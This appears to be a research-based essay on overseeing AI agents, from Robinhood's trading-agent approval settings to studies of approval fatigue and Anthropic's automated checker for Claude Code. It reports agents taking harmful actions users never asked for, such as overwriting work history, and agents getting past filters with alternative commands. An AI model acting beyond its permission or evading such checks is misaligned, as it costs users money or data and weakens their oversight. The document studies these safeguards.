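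Beginners are also poorly equipped to choose a model. Few retail users would know how Luna and Sol differ in trading, so many may choose by price. According to Roberts, Robinhood planned to offer Luna, the lower-end model, free until the end of 2026 and charge for the others by usage. If Luna misreads instructions more often, its users will have more mistakes to catch. Robinhood has not published error rates that would let users compare the models.

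Robinhood seems to have released the in-app agent gradually. Roberts reported that all of the company's roughly 29 million customers would have access that week, but Robinhood announced it as "coming soon to eligible U.S. customers". According to 金融界, chief executive Vlad Tenev told analysts on October 27 that customers could now use agents directly in the app, but that the in-app features were still at an early stage.

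### What each control asks of the user

**The separate account** requires one decision, which the user can make calmly and in advance. Depositing $500 sets a hard limit that applies even when the user isn't watching. However, the agent can still make bad purchases and lose the whole $500. The limit also weakens if the user keeps adding money or lets the agent borrow. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which covers employees who tested the in-app agent before its release, allows for accounts that trade on margin (with money borrowed from the broker). Losses in such an account can exceed the original investment.

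Users can also limit how much the agent trades at a time, according to Roberts. A limit of $100 per trade would not have stopped any of the 26 ROAR purchases in the earlier example, because each was for $100. Catching that mistake would require a limit on the total traded per day.

**Approval of each trade** is Robinhood's default, so users who never open the settings get a request for every trade. News coverage described the setting in different ways. PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) has the exception, trading without approval, in its title and the default in its summary. Roberts wrote that users can "opt for" confirmation, which could suggest that it is off by default. Users with approval fatigue can turn off all the requests with one change.

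Customers with outside agents may not have the same protection. The comparison site Finder, which earns money from some of the firms it features, reports that Robinhood is still rolling out trade approvals for these agents, so some customers don't have them. Without that setting, the agent's instructions and the AI service's settings apparently determine whether the user sees an approval request. At the May launch, Robinhood (2026) promised that agents would preview orders "when appropriate", a phrase open to wide interpretation.

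**Notifications and the activity feed** require the user to remember the mandate and compare each trade with it. Robinhood sends a push notification whenever an agent trades, and the app shows the agent's activity along with its profit or loss. The profit or loss figure could distract the user from the comparison. If ROAR's price recovered in the afternoon, the 26 mistaken purchases would show a gain, and the user might never ask why the agent had made so many.

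Robinhood can compare the customer's instructions with the agent's trades more directly. According to the May announcement, its support team can review what the customer asked for and what the agent did if a trade looks wrong. A feed that showed the original instruction beside each trade would give the user some of the same information before any dispute arose.

**Disconnection** takes one tap, but the user has to know that something is wrong. As at Interactive Brokers, disconnecting may leave pending orders in place. Under the employee testing agreement, pausing or disabling the in-app agent doesn't cancel orders Robinhood has already received. Robinhood also told testers not to submit formal complaints in the chat, because the agent doesn't log them or pass them on. A customer who has managed the whole account by chatting could easily submit a complaint there by mistake.

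**Loops**, which Robinhood still listed as "coming soon" at the end of October, will let users turn a strategy into a standing instruction, such as an overnight search for opportunities. Users will need to anticipate situations that may arise while a Loop runs, and remember afterwards that it is still running.

The testing agreement describes "automations" that appear to be the same feature or an early form of it. They could run as often as once a minute. An agent that made the earlier ROAR mistake while checking the price every minute could make 390 purchases in one trading session and spend $39,000. With $500 in the account, it would run out of money within five minutes, whereas an agent that checked every fifteen minutes would take an hour. The hard limit caps the loss at the same amount in both cases, but the user has far less time to step in when the agent checks every minute.

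The agreement leaves it unclear whether approval requests would apply to these automations. One passage says they trade without the user if approvals are off, which implies that they would otherwise ask for approval. Another treats creating an automation as a way of enabling trades without review, and says that testers who want the normal order screens back must both turn approvals on and pause or delete their automations. If approvals do apply, an overnight strategy could stall until the user responds, which would give users a strong reason to turn approvals off. If they don't, the default protects users less than it appears to.

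Longer trading hours will make agents harder to oversee. Robinhood already lets customers trade hundreds of stocks and funds 120 hours a week, from Sunday evening to Friday evening, and plans to add weekends for some of them. Customers could then trade those around the clock, 168 hours a week, and nobody can personally watch an agent for all of that time.

### Why the credit card has a different default

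Robinhood also launched an agentic credit card in May. Unlike the in-app trading agent, the card's agent can make purchases without asking the user by default. During set-up, the user connects the agent to a separate virtual card, sets a spending limit and chooses whether to require approval for each purchase. The agent can't see the user's main card number, and the user can delete the virtual card at any time.

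An agent could reasonably ask users about shopping less often than about trading. A user who told an agent to buy a five-star dog toy for no more than $30 can tell whether it obeyed from the receipt, or at the latest when the parcel arrives. Most people can judge a dog toy better than a stock, so in the three-factor model they are more likely to recognise a shopping mistake once they look.

Some purchases are hard to undo. Robinhood's examples include booking an exclusive restaurant and buying the cheapest available flight, but a ticket for the wrong day may be worthless. A monthly limit also resets, so the same loss can happen again the next month. A user who sets a $200 limit and never checks could lose $2,400 in a year, so the choice of limit matters more than it seems to at set-up.

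### Disclosures and missing information

Robinhood makes customers responsible for "ensuring the agent is operating as intended", even though it warns in the same disclosures that agents' strategies may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time". The company nevertheless promised in its May announcement that customers would keep oversight of their agents "24/7". That promise isn't false, because the buttons and feeds are available at all hours, but customers can't use them while they are asleep.

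It is better to give this warning than to leave it out. Still, it doesn't tell users which parts of monitoring are difficult or what they could do about them, such as depositing less money or using slower strategies. The product page for the in-app agent has another weakness. Its disclosures still describe connecting a third-party agent, and state that Robinhood does not control or supervise such agents. With the in-app version, Robinhood selects the models on offer and supplies the tools and the screens, although other companies make the models. A customer reading that page would struggle to work out what, if anything, Robinhood checks. (What the broker legally owes the customer is a separate question.)

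Robinhood's *Disclosure Library*, which has entries up to October 30, lists dozens of legal documents, but none mentions agentic trading or Robinhood Agents in its title. The general customer agreement may include relevant terms, since Robinhood revised it on September 30, the day after announcing the in-app agent. The detailed terms about missing information come from the employee testing agreement. They show which risks Robinhood had in mind before the release, but the terms for customers may differ.

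Under that agreement, a tester who turns approvals off or creates an automation may not see information that would normally appear when someone places a trade, including market data, quotes, disclosures and confirmations, "whether or not its display or delivery is required by law". The information stays available in the account, in trade confirmations and in statements, but the tester is responsible for finding it. Robinhood also disclaims liability for the missing information as far as the law allows. A notice counts as received when Robinhood sends or posts it, even if the tester never opens it.

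For a single trade, this could mean that the user doesn't see the price or a warning that the stock is unusually risky before buying. In the FCA's experiments, clear information improved people's understanding of risk, so removing it probably takes away some users' chance to catch a mistake, even though many people would have skimmed that screen. This is an inference, because the participants were reading adverts and web pages rather than supervising an agent.

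The tested agent also keeps a memory of the user's holdings and earlier conversations, which influences its later actions. A user might mention in June that they like electric cars and find the agent favouring carmakers in September, with nothing in their latest instruction to explain why. Testers could ask the agent to show its memory and correct it, which is useful if they know they can.

### One approval at Public, and other rivals

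Public instead has users approve a plan in advance. Under its *Agentic Brokerage Agreement*, Public then neither alerts them before a transaction nor waits for their confirmation.

A ROAR buyer with Robinhood's default setting would get up to 26 approval requests, and might notice by the third or fourth that something was wrong. At Public, the buyer would have one good chance to notice, when the confirmation screen shows how often the agent will buy. Robinhood's requests give more protection against unforeseen events, as long as the user is still reading them.

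Public's users must also promptly review completed transactions, and if something goes wrong they must act immediately to limit their losses, for instance by pausing the agent. Telling customer support is not enough. Public can suspend the service without notice, so someone relying on an agent to sell in a falling market would need to check that it was still running. Public also takes no responsibility if faulty outside data causes an agent to trade, or not to trade.

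Several other brokers have similar products. According to Finder, Webull lets all its US clients connect outside agents, which can trade futures and event contracts as well as stocks. SoFi's Composer tool carries out predefined strategies that the user has reviewed. Roberts reports that eToro, Coinbase and Public let users connect agents through MCP, but Finder says Public keeps its AI inside its own app. Public may offer both or may have changed its approach.

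The range of products also affects whether a hard limit, such as a small deposit, caps a user's losses. Someone who buys $500 of shares without borrowing can lose no more than $500. Futures are leveraged, so a trader can lose more than the money put up.

### What the adoption figures count

| Date in 2026 | Figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Early July | More than 70,000 accounts | The Information |
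| Late September | More than 150,000 customers with accounts | Robinhood |
| October 27 | More than $250 million held in the accounts | 金融界 |
| Undated | About 200,000 customers with accounts and more than $1.6 billion traded | Finder, citing Robinhood |

The number of accounts grew quickly, but 150,000 is only about 0.5% of Robinhood's customers. If there were about 200,000 accounts by late October, the average one held around $1,250. Together, the accounts held less than a thousandth of the nearly $400 billion on Robinhood's platform.

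An open account may not have an agent actively trading in it. In July, a Robinhood executive told The Information that some customers seemed to use the accounts mainly for research. Others set agents against each other or compared an agent's results with their own. Because these customers are experimenting with small sums, they may be watching more closely than people who later hand over larger sums and get used to the agent.

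If the figures from Finder and 金融界 are roughly comparable, customers' agentic accounts had traded $1.6 billion, more than six times what they held. If half of that was purchases, the accounts bought about three times their final balance within a few months, whereas the average household in Barber and Odean's study of the 1990s replaced three quarters of its portfolio in a year. Finder's figure is for "notional" volume, which can count an option at the value of the shares behind it and so make the total look larger. The figures may reflect heavy trading, but a small number of very active accounts could have done most of it, so we can't tell from them how much a typical agent trades.

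Agents use Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day. Most of these uses are not trades, although Roberts described them as agents "transacting". An early list on Robinhood's help pages names ten tools. One places an order, one cancels it, and the other eight look up prices, holdings and similar information, or simulate an order.

Thirty million tool uses a day across 150,000 accounts is an average of 200 per account. An agent that checked one price every minute during a normal trading session would use a tool 390 times without buying anything. The $1.6 billion traded since the launch also suggests that most tool uses are not trades. Even if the average trade were only $100, that total would amount to 16 million trades, or about half of a single day's tool uses.

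Small balances also make fixed costs important. Robinhood plans to sell subscriptions to data sources for its in-app agents, mostly at $5 to $10 a month, with one options tool at $30. On an account of $1,250, a $10 subscription costs almost 10% of the balance a year, and a $30 one costs 29%. An agent would have to beat a free alternative by that much to cover the cost of its data. Charges for using the model are extra, though Robinhood executives told Roberts that these would be negligible for most transactions.

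Robinhood has not published how many users turn approvals off, how often agents trade, what their users earn or how often users reject a proposed trade. The rejection rate would be particularly useful if Robinhood also asked users why they rejected trades. A 1% rate could mean that agents rarely make mistakes or that users rarely read the proposals. Checking a sample of approved trades against the users' instructions would help to tell which. Robinhood probably has the records to do this for its in-app agent, since it logged testers' prompts and the agent's actions.

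### When many agents make the same choice

Suppose that 5,000 people ask their agents one morning to find a promising small technology company, and 2,000 of the agents propose buying $200 of the same stock. Each user sees a small order that fits the mandate. Together the orders total $400,000, which could push up the price if the stock normally trades $1 million a day. If the price rose by 5% and then fell back, someone who bought at the top would lose about $10, which would look like ordinary bad luck.

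Reading the approval request more carefully wouldn't help, because the problem isn't in any single order. In the three-factor model, the user's chance of recognising the problem is close to zero however long they look. Rejecting the order would protect that user but remove only $200 of the $400,000.

Roberts raises the possibility of agents conferring with one another and moving into or out of an asset together. Agents that run on the same model, read the same data and receive similar instructions could also make the same trades without conferring. Robinhood's app offers only a few models and makes one of them free, which may lead more users to choose it. One of the planned data subscriptions detects stocks that are going viral on social media, so it would direct all its subscribers' agents to the same stocks.

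There are also reasons to expect less herding. Users have different holdings and goals, and the inconsistency that makes a single language model harder to supervise would spread many agents' trades across more stocks. Fixed plans like Public's are easier to supervise but make herding more likely. Public's agreement lets users share their agents publicly, so if others adopt a shared agent, many accounts could follow exactly the same rules.

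Approval requests might reduce herding by accident, because users answer them at different times and some never do. If many users turn approvals off and run a Loop that checks the market every morning, their agents could place the same orders within minutes of each other. Selling could be worse, because a fall in price could trigger many agents' sell orders, which could push the price low enough to trigger more.

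All of this is inference from how the products work and from the herding on Robinhood between 2018 and 2020, when users were influenced by the same on-screen list of stocks. Researchers could test it by giving the same models the portfolios and instructions of many different users, then counting how often the models chose the same stocks on the same day. Comparing the results with those from a second group of models, or from people without agents, would show whether the overlap was unusual. Robinhood could run a similar test with its own order records.

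A broker can spot herding much more easily than its customers can, because it sees all their orders. Whether herding would make or lose the broker money is less clear. The Information explains that trading firms pay Robinhood for customers' orders partly because those orders usually don't signal a wider market move. The firms might pay less for a rush of identical orders, but they might pay more for orders from agents whose strategies are easy to predict.

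The broker could warn users by adding a line to the approval request, such as "2,000 other agents proposed this stock today", but some users could take the warning as a recommendation. In the Ontario experiment, labelling stocks as the most actively traded increased trading in them. The broker could instead cap how much of a small company's stock agents can buy in total each hour, or spread their orders over the day. Either measure would work even if users noticed nothing, though some orders would execute late or at a worse price.

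## How people handle repeated approval requests in a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users to approve individual actions. Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of those requests. In a test, paid participants stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and they did worse after answering many requests. Robinhood has not published similar figures on how often its customers reject the trades an agent proposes.

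These results apply to trading agents only by inference, but users of coding and trading agents are in a similar position. They hand over a task to save time, then have to judge the agent's steps one by one while wanting the task finished.

### Approving actions and rejecting plans

To fix a bug in a website, Claude Code might need to run a command that installs extra software. In manual mode, it stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The user can allow the command, refuse it, or tell the agent to stop asking about commands of that kind.

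Claude Code users approved 97% of individual requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an August post announcing that an automated checker would take over most of these decisions. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had reported a figure of 93%. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests.

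Many users had also arranged to see fewer requests. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's command-line users had created a rule that let some commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests switched off. The 97% figure therefore covers only the requests that people still saw.

A high approval rate, like a low rejection rate for trades, could mean that most requests were harmless or that few people read them. Anthropic accepts that most requests were probably safe, but argues that a rate this high suggests many people approve requests by reflex.

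The 39% is easier to interpret, because people can hardly reject so many plans without reading some of them. But it doesn't show that they caught mistakes. A user may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach or want to add something, and changing a plan takes little effort before any work has started.

People can also engage closely with an agent's work and still adopt the choices it favours. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts worked on a statistical analysis with Claude Code. In 86% of cases, they chose the option that the agent had been randomly assigned to favour. If investors respond similarly, someone reviewing a plan on Public might correct its details without questioning the strategy.

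### One dangerous command per session

To test how well people catch harmful requests, Anthropic planted some in a coding study with 1,053 testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and the dangerous command did not run in either case.

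The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated checker, a second AI model that reviews an action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Tester approved | Tester refused |
|---|---|---|
| Checker allowed | 110 | 6 |
| Checker blocked | 800 | 137 |

*Number of dangerous commands, calculated from the totals that Anthropic reports.*

The testers would have added little as a backup to the checker. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the checker let through, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the checker alone.

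Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it came early in a session, but only about 5% of the time when it came after 50 or more other requests. This looks like approval fatigue, though Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing at random. If the testers who reached 50 requests were those who clicked fastest, they may have been less careful from the start. Testers near the end of a paid session may also have just wanted to finish.

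The true figure for ordinary users could be higher or lower than 13.6%. Testers had no files of their own to lose and could reasonably assume that a test environment was safe, so the test may have made people look worse than they are. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, and the command was clearly dangerous, which should have made it easier to catch.

The number of dangerous commands caught also doesn't measure false alarms. A checker that blocked everything would score 100% and be useless. In March, Anthropic had tested for false alarms on 10,000 actions from its employees' work, and the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. But it missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Often it identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up"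 some work as permission to overwrite the work's history.

Anthropic has an interest in these results because it sells a product that becomes more useful when people leave it running for hours, and it published the comparison while making the checker the default. But it also published the 17% miss rate, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for a moderate bias in the test to reverse. Still, the result shows that a checker can beat people who click through requests, not that it would beat someone who reads each one carefully.

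Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the checker. But users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and a model judged how harmful each action was.

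### Why attention might fade

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising an agent wears down the abilities that supervision requires. People handle routine decisions quickly and by habit, and find it hard to switch to slow, careful thought mid-task. When an agent is usually right, its user also gets little practice at noticing errors. This position paper draws together earlier research and doesn't test approval requests.

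At least three causes could produce a decline like the one in Anthropic's test. One is habituation, in which people respond less to something because they have seen it many times, as researchers have found with computer security warnings. Another is tiredness. A third is experience, since someone who has seen 50 harmless requests may sensibly expect the next one to be harmless too. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and each takes 15 seconds to read, a user who reads them all spends, on average, more than four hours reading for every harmful request.

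Anthropic's test can't show how much each cause contributed, which matters because the causes need different remedies. Changing a warning's appearance might reduce habituation, and rest might help with tiredness, but neither gives people a better reason to read requests that are almost always harmless. To give them one, the app would have to ask less often and mainly about actions that are more likely to be wrong.

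### What developers report about their own habits

Two independent surveys suggest that people approve many requests without reading them closely. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on approval. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim, and 21% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after a run of similar requests.

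These are self-reports, and few people like to admit carelessness, so the real decline may be larger. However, about 77% of respondents said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. A user of a trading agent might likewise skim small, familiar purchases but look closely at a large or strange one.

Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a sign of what users want, because it may reflect fatigue or a deadline. If a trading app offered to turn off approval requests after a user approved 50 trades in a row, it could be removing them just when the user had stopped reading them.

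Developers who carefully review a coding agent's code don't necessarily review the actions it asks to take as carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. An investor who studies an agent's results every weekend may similarly approve its orders during the week with barely a look.

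Of the developers who were aware of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how long and how often people had used agents. For most kinds of action, developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving without close review more often than others did.

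The survey doesn't establish that awareness makes people careless, because it recorded everything at one moment, and approving a lot of actions may itself lead people to hear about more problems. The sample is also far from representative, since Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing those that looked rushed, duplicated or otherwise unreliable. But the results give little reason to expect that warning people about what agents can do wrong will make them read each request.

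Developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed in the code, were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands. This may be because a diff gives people something definite to check, or because careful people are more likely to inspect diffs.

### Requests that don't show what will happen

Some approval requests give even an attentive user too little information to make a sensible decision. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request lacked information the user needed. A few reports involved both.

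The typical problem was that the request showed a command but not its effect. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks like a routine installation, but the file it runs could contain anything, and a user cannot tell what the file does by reading the command more carefully.

The reports can't show how often this happens, because people post about disasters and not about the thousands of requests that went fine. Most of the blame in the reports doesn't fall on users. Failures in the software around the model, such as filters that an agent could get past by using a different command, contributed to 218 of the 290 reports, and the model's own errors contributed to 168.

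A trade request is easier to read than a computer command, but it can also omit important context. "Buy $100 of ROAR" describes the order accurately but doesn't show that it is the fourteenth such order since the morning, which the user would need to know to spot the misread instruction. Researchers have begun testing screens that show how an agent's actions add up, as in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026).

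Zhong and colleagues' remedy is to let the agent work on a protected version of the files, so that the user can review the changes at the end and discard any they don't want. This suits files better than finished trades, which can't be reversed. Even with files, 40% of the incidents whose outcome Zhong and colleagues could determine caused at least some permanent loss.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

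Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

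Anthropic suggests that experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, so a low number of approvals may not always be a sign of neglect. Watching might even be a better use of attention, since someone who isn't answering harmless requests has more time to look at the whole task.

The data don't show that this method catches more mistakes. Users have more chances to interrupt an agent that runs freely, so a higher interruption rate could mean only that more goes wrong partway through. In a sample of interruptions, users made 32% of them to supply missing technical information or corrections, but 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others because they already had enough help. People who reach 750 sessions also differ from those who give up after ten, and may have interrupted more from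 the beginning.

Interrupting an agent works less well for trading than for coding. A coding task can take several minutes and leave a visible record, so a user who is watching can often stop it halfway, but a single market order can't be stopped partway through. An agent could announce its plan and wait a few minutes before trading, but that would help only users who were watching, and many people want a trading agent so that they don't have to watch.

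### An illustration with 200 orders

A calculation illustrates what these detection rates could mean for an investor. All the numbers except the 13.6% are invented, and nobody knows whether that rate holds for trades.

Suppose an agent proposes 200 orders a year, and four of them are harmful and would lose $250 each, or $1,000 in total. If the user spends 15 seconds on each approval request, reviewing them takes 50 minutes a year. If the user stops 13.6% of the harmful orders, they save an expected $136. If a hard limit instead capped the loss on each order at $100, the four harmful orders would lose $400, saving $600 even if the user reviewed none of the requests.

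| Protection | Expected saving | User's time per year |
|---|---|---|
| Approval requests | $136 | 50 minutes |
| $100 cap on each loss | $600 | None after set-up |
| Both | $654 | 50 minutes |

Without the cap, approval requests save $136 for 50 minutes of the user's time, a better hourly rate than most people earn. With the cap in place, the same 50 minutes saves only about $54 more, because each order the user stops would have lost less. Approval requests alone would match the cap only if the user caught 60% of the harmful orders.

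The average also doesn't show how unreliable the approvals are. If the user has a 13.6% chance of stopping each harmful order, independently of the others, there is a 56% chance that they stop none of the four, whereas the cap works every time. The expected saving would be $170 at the early-session rate of 17% and $50 at the late-session rate of 5%.

The comparison favors the cap, though, because it ignores the cap's effect on the other 196 orders. Brokers can easily limit the size of an order, but they can't guarantee a limit on the loss because the price can fall sharply before anyone can sell. The surest way to cap the loss at $100 is to allow no purchase above $100, which also shrinks the good purchases. If the user forgoes more than about $3 in gains on each good order, the total exceeds the $600. A cap on each order also wouldn't limit the total loss from a mistake like the repeated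 ROAR purchases.

### What may differ for trades

An investor would usually get far fewer requests than a programmer. Anthropic describes developers making dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, whereas an investor placing 200 orders a year would make about four a week. At that pace it would take three months to reach 50 requests, the point at which testers were catching only about 5% of dangerous commands. The testers' catch rate fell within a single session, and an investor's attention may well recover when requests are days apart. A fast-trading agent would remove this advantage, since the misread ROAR instruction could produce 26 requests in one day.

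Trade requests are also more uniform than a coding agent's requests, since each shows a security, an amount and perhaps a price. This makes an odd request easier to spot, such as an order for $10,000 after a month of $100 orders. It also makes habituation more likely, and an order for the wrong company would look much like the right one if their ticker symbols were similar.

Investors have their own money at stake, unlike Anthropic's testers, so there is good reason to expect them to take more care. The 13.6% figure could be much too low for someone approving a $5,000 purchase. However, surveyed developers working on dangerous systems didn't report closer review, so higher stakes may not lead to more care. But a developer's mistake often harms an employer or a customer, and none of this evidence measures how people respond to approval requests when they would pay for a mistake themselves.

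In October 2026, Anthropic announced that the automated checker would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its main paid plans. The change could also affect investors, especially Robinhood customers who connect Claude and don't yet have the broker's own approval setting. The checker is designed to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own systems. A stock purchase is hard to reverse and happens outside those systems, but the user may well have asked for it. Anthropic didn't explain in its announcement how the checker treats trades.

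The most important difference may be that a bad order often doesn't look bad. For example, an order for an overpriced stock looks just like an order for an underpriced one. The command in Anthropic's test, by contrast, was visibly dangerous, so a tester who read it could in principle have recognised the danger. In the three-factor model, the 13.6% combines looking and recognising, and the test made recognising about as easy as it can be.

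For the same reason, the checker's 89% wouldn't apply to investment decisions. A similar checker for trades could compare each order with the user's instructions and the account's history. It might then block the second ROAR purchase of the day and ask the user what "every time" meant, but the same information wouldn't show whether ROAR was worth buying at all.

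## Experiments on what approvers see and when they are asked

In an experiment with 80 volunteers, people approved 55% of unsafe requests when they saw an ordinary prompt and 24% when the screen spelled out the consequences. With the consequences shown, they also took about twice as long and refused more of the good requests. In another experiment, people who wrote permission rules in advance had weaker protection than people who decided on every action, mainly because they set most of their rules to "ask me".

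None of these participants were investors approving trades, so the results apply to trading agents only by inference. The evidence on hard limits is more direct, though much of it comes from groups that build or sell trading agents.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people supervise a web agent on pages designed to mislead users. The researchers built 16 websites, each with one "dark pattern", a design that pushes users towards a choice they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator, which uses a web browser, on the other eight. They watched recordings rather than a live agent. They could pause the video, and they skipped the rest of a task if they disagreed with what Operator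 was doing.

Across the 16 tasks, people avoided the manipulation an average of 72% of the time alone and 85% when supervising. Tang and colleagues say supervision helped in 14 tasks, but their figures show an improvement in only ten. In four others, everyone avoided the manipulation either way, and in the other two tasks, people did worse when supervising. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person's choice could move a result by nine percentage points.

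Much of the improvement may have come from Operator itself. The researchers had already run it on the same websites without a supervisor, and it avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. Supervisors did worst on those five tasks, avoiding the manipulation about 54% of the time on average. The experiment compared supervised agents with people working alone, so it can't show how much supervision improves an agent's results.

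Supervisors often stopped a task without having spotted the manipulation, because Operator had done something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. This kept them safe, but every website contained a manipulation, so the study couldn't measure how often the same caution would stop a harmless task.

Participants' attention also narrowed to whatever the agent had chosen. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks where they supervised the agent and 59% of the tasks they did alone. After Operator picked a product, one participant said, "I did not even see other ones". An investor reviewing a stock proposed by an agent may also overlook the alternatives.

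Supervising was also mentally demanding. Eight participants said they switched between a panel showing the agent's plan and another showing its actions, and often missed actions when the screen changed quickly. Thirteen could see what the agent did but had to guess why. One assumed it had picked the cheapest product. Another wanted the agent to offer its top three choices and let the user decide, which a trading app could also do.

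### Four screens for the same request

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes an experiment on what an approval screen should contain. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file it built from the individual invoices. The reviewer has to connect this request to the agent's earlier steps to see that it breaks the instruction.

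The researchers assigned 20 people to each of four screens:

- **The ordinary prompt** gave a short description of the action.
- **The detailed prompt** added exactly what the agent would do, such as which file it would send and to whom.
- **The full log** added the user's original instruction and a list of everything the agent had done, in time order.
- **The consequence screen** contained the same facts as the log but arranged them around the decision. It repeated the user's instruction and stated in one place how the action related to earlier steps, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. It didn't say whether this broke the instruction.

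Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Good requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 55% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| Detailed prompt | 43% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Full log | 33% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| Consequence screen | 24% | 14% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from simply showing people the facts. Arranging the facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, people approved about 8 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with the consequence screen than with the log, with a plausible range from 20 points fewer to 4 points more. People did equally badly with the two screens on problems that depended on a chain of earlier steps, approving 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each.

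Unsafe requests would be much rarer in ordinary use, which makes the extra time and the wrongly refused requests matter more. If one request in 100 were unsafe and people made errors at the same rates as in the experiment, the consequence screen would catch one more unsafe request than the ordinary prompt for about every 325 requests. Over those 325 requests, the user would also take roughly an hour and a half longer and refuse about 19 more good requests. This could be worthwhile if the unsafe request would have emptied the account, but not if it would have lost $20. People's attention might also fade over hundreds of harmless requests, as it seemed to in Anthropic's coding test.

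The consequence screen relies on software that tracks what the agent has done and how its files relate to one another. In a separate test without human reviewers, the researchers let that software block actions. Without blocking, two agents carried out harmful actions in 52 and 58 of 120 runs designed to provoke them. Blocking reduced these to 6 and 7, but each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. Automatic blocking worked well when the software could compare an action with a clear instruction. However, in a test on 120 violations, the software missed seven outright, and in such cases the consequence screen could falsely reassure the user.

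### Rules that users write in advance

A user could avoid many approval requests by deciding in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, travel and purchases. Seven actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, were "overreach", meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

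One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only on actions that an AI model had flagged as needing a decision. The third group set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
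| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when the user was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

*Averages from Yan.*

The rules blocked the least overreach because most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and "never" for only 16. The system therefore asked them about most of the overreach, and they approved two thirds of it. An "allow" rule automatically approved only 15 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

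It isn't clear why the people who had written rules approved more. They may have felt they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan didn't test that. Some approvals were reasonable, since an action can go beyond the task and still be welcome. For example, all 31 rule-writers who were asked about calling the airport to confirm the flight approved it. Even so, the rule-writers had the highest approval rate for each of the seven actions.

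The comparison with automated review is less certain than the comparison with approving everything, because it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple tests. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after the initial random assignment. Among participants recruited earlier, the rules group, which had only 16 members, still blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved everything.

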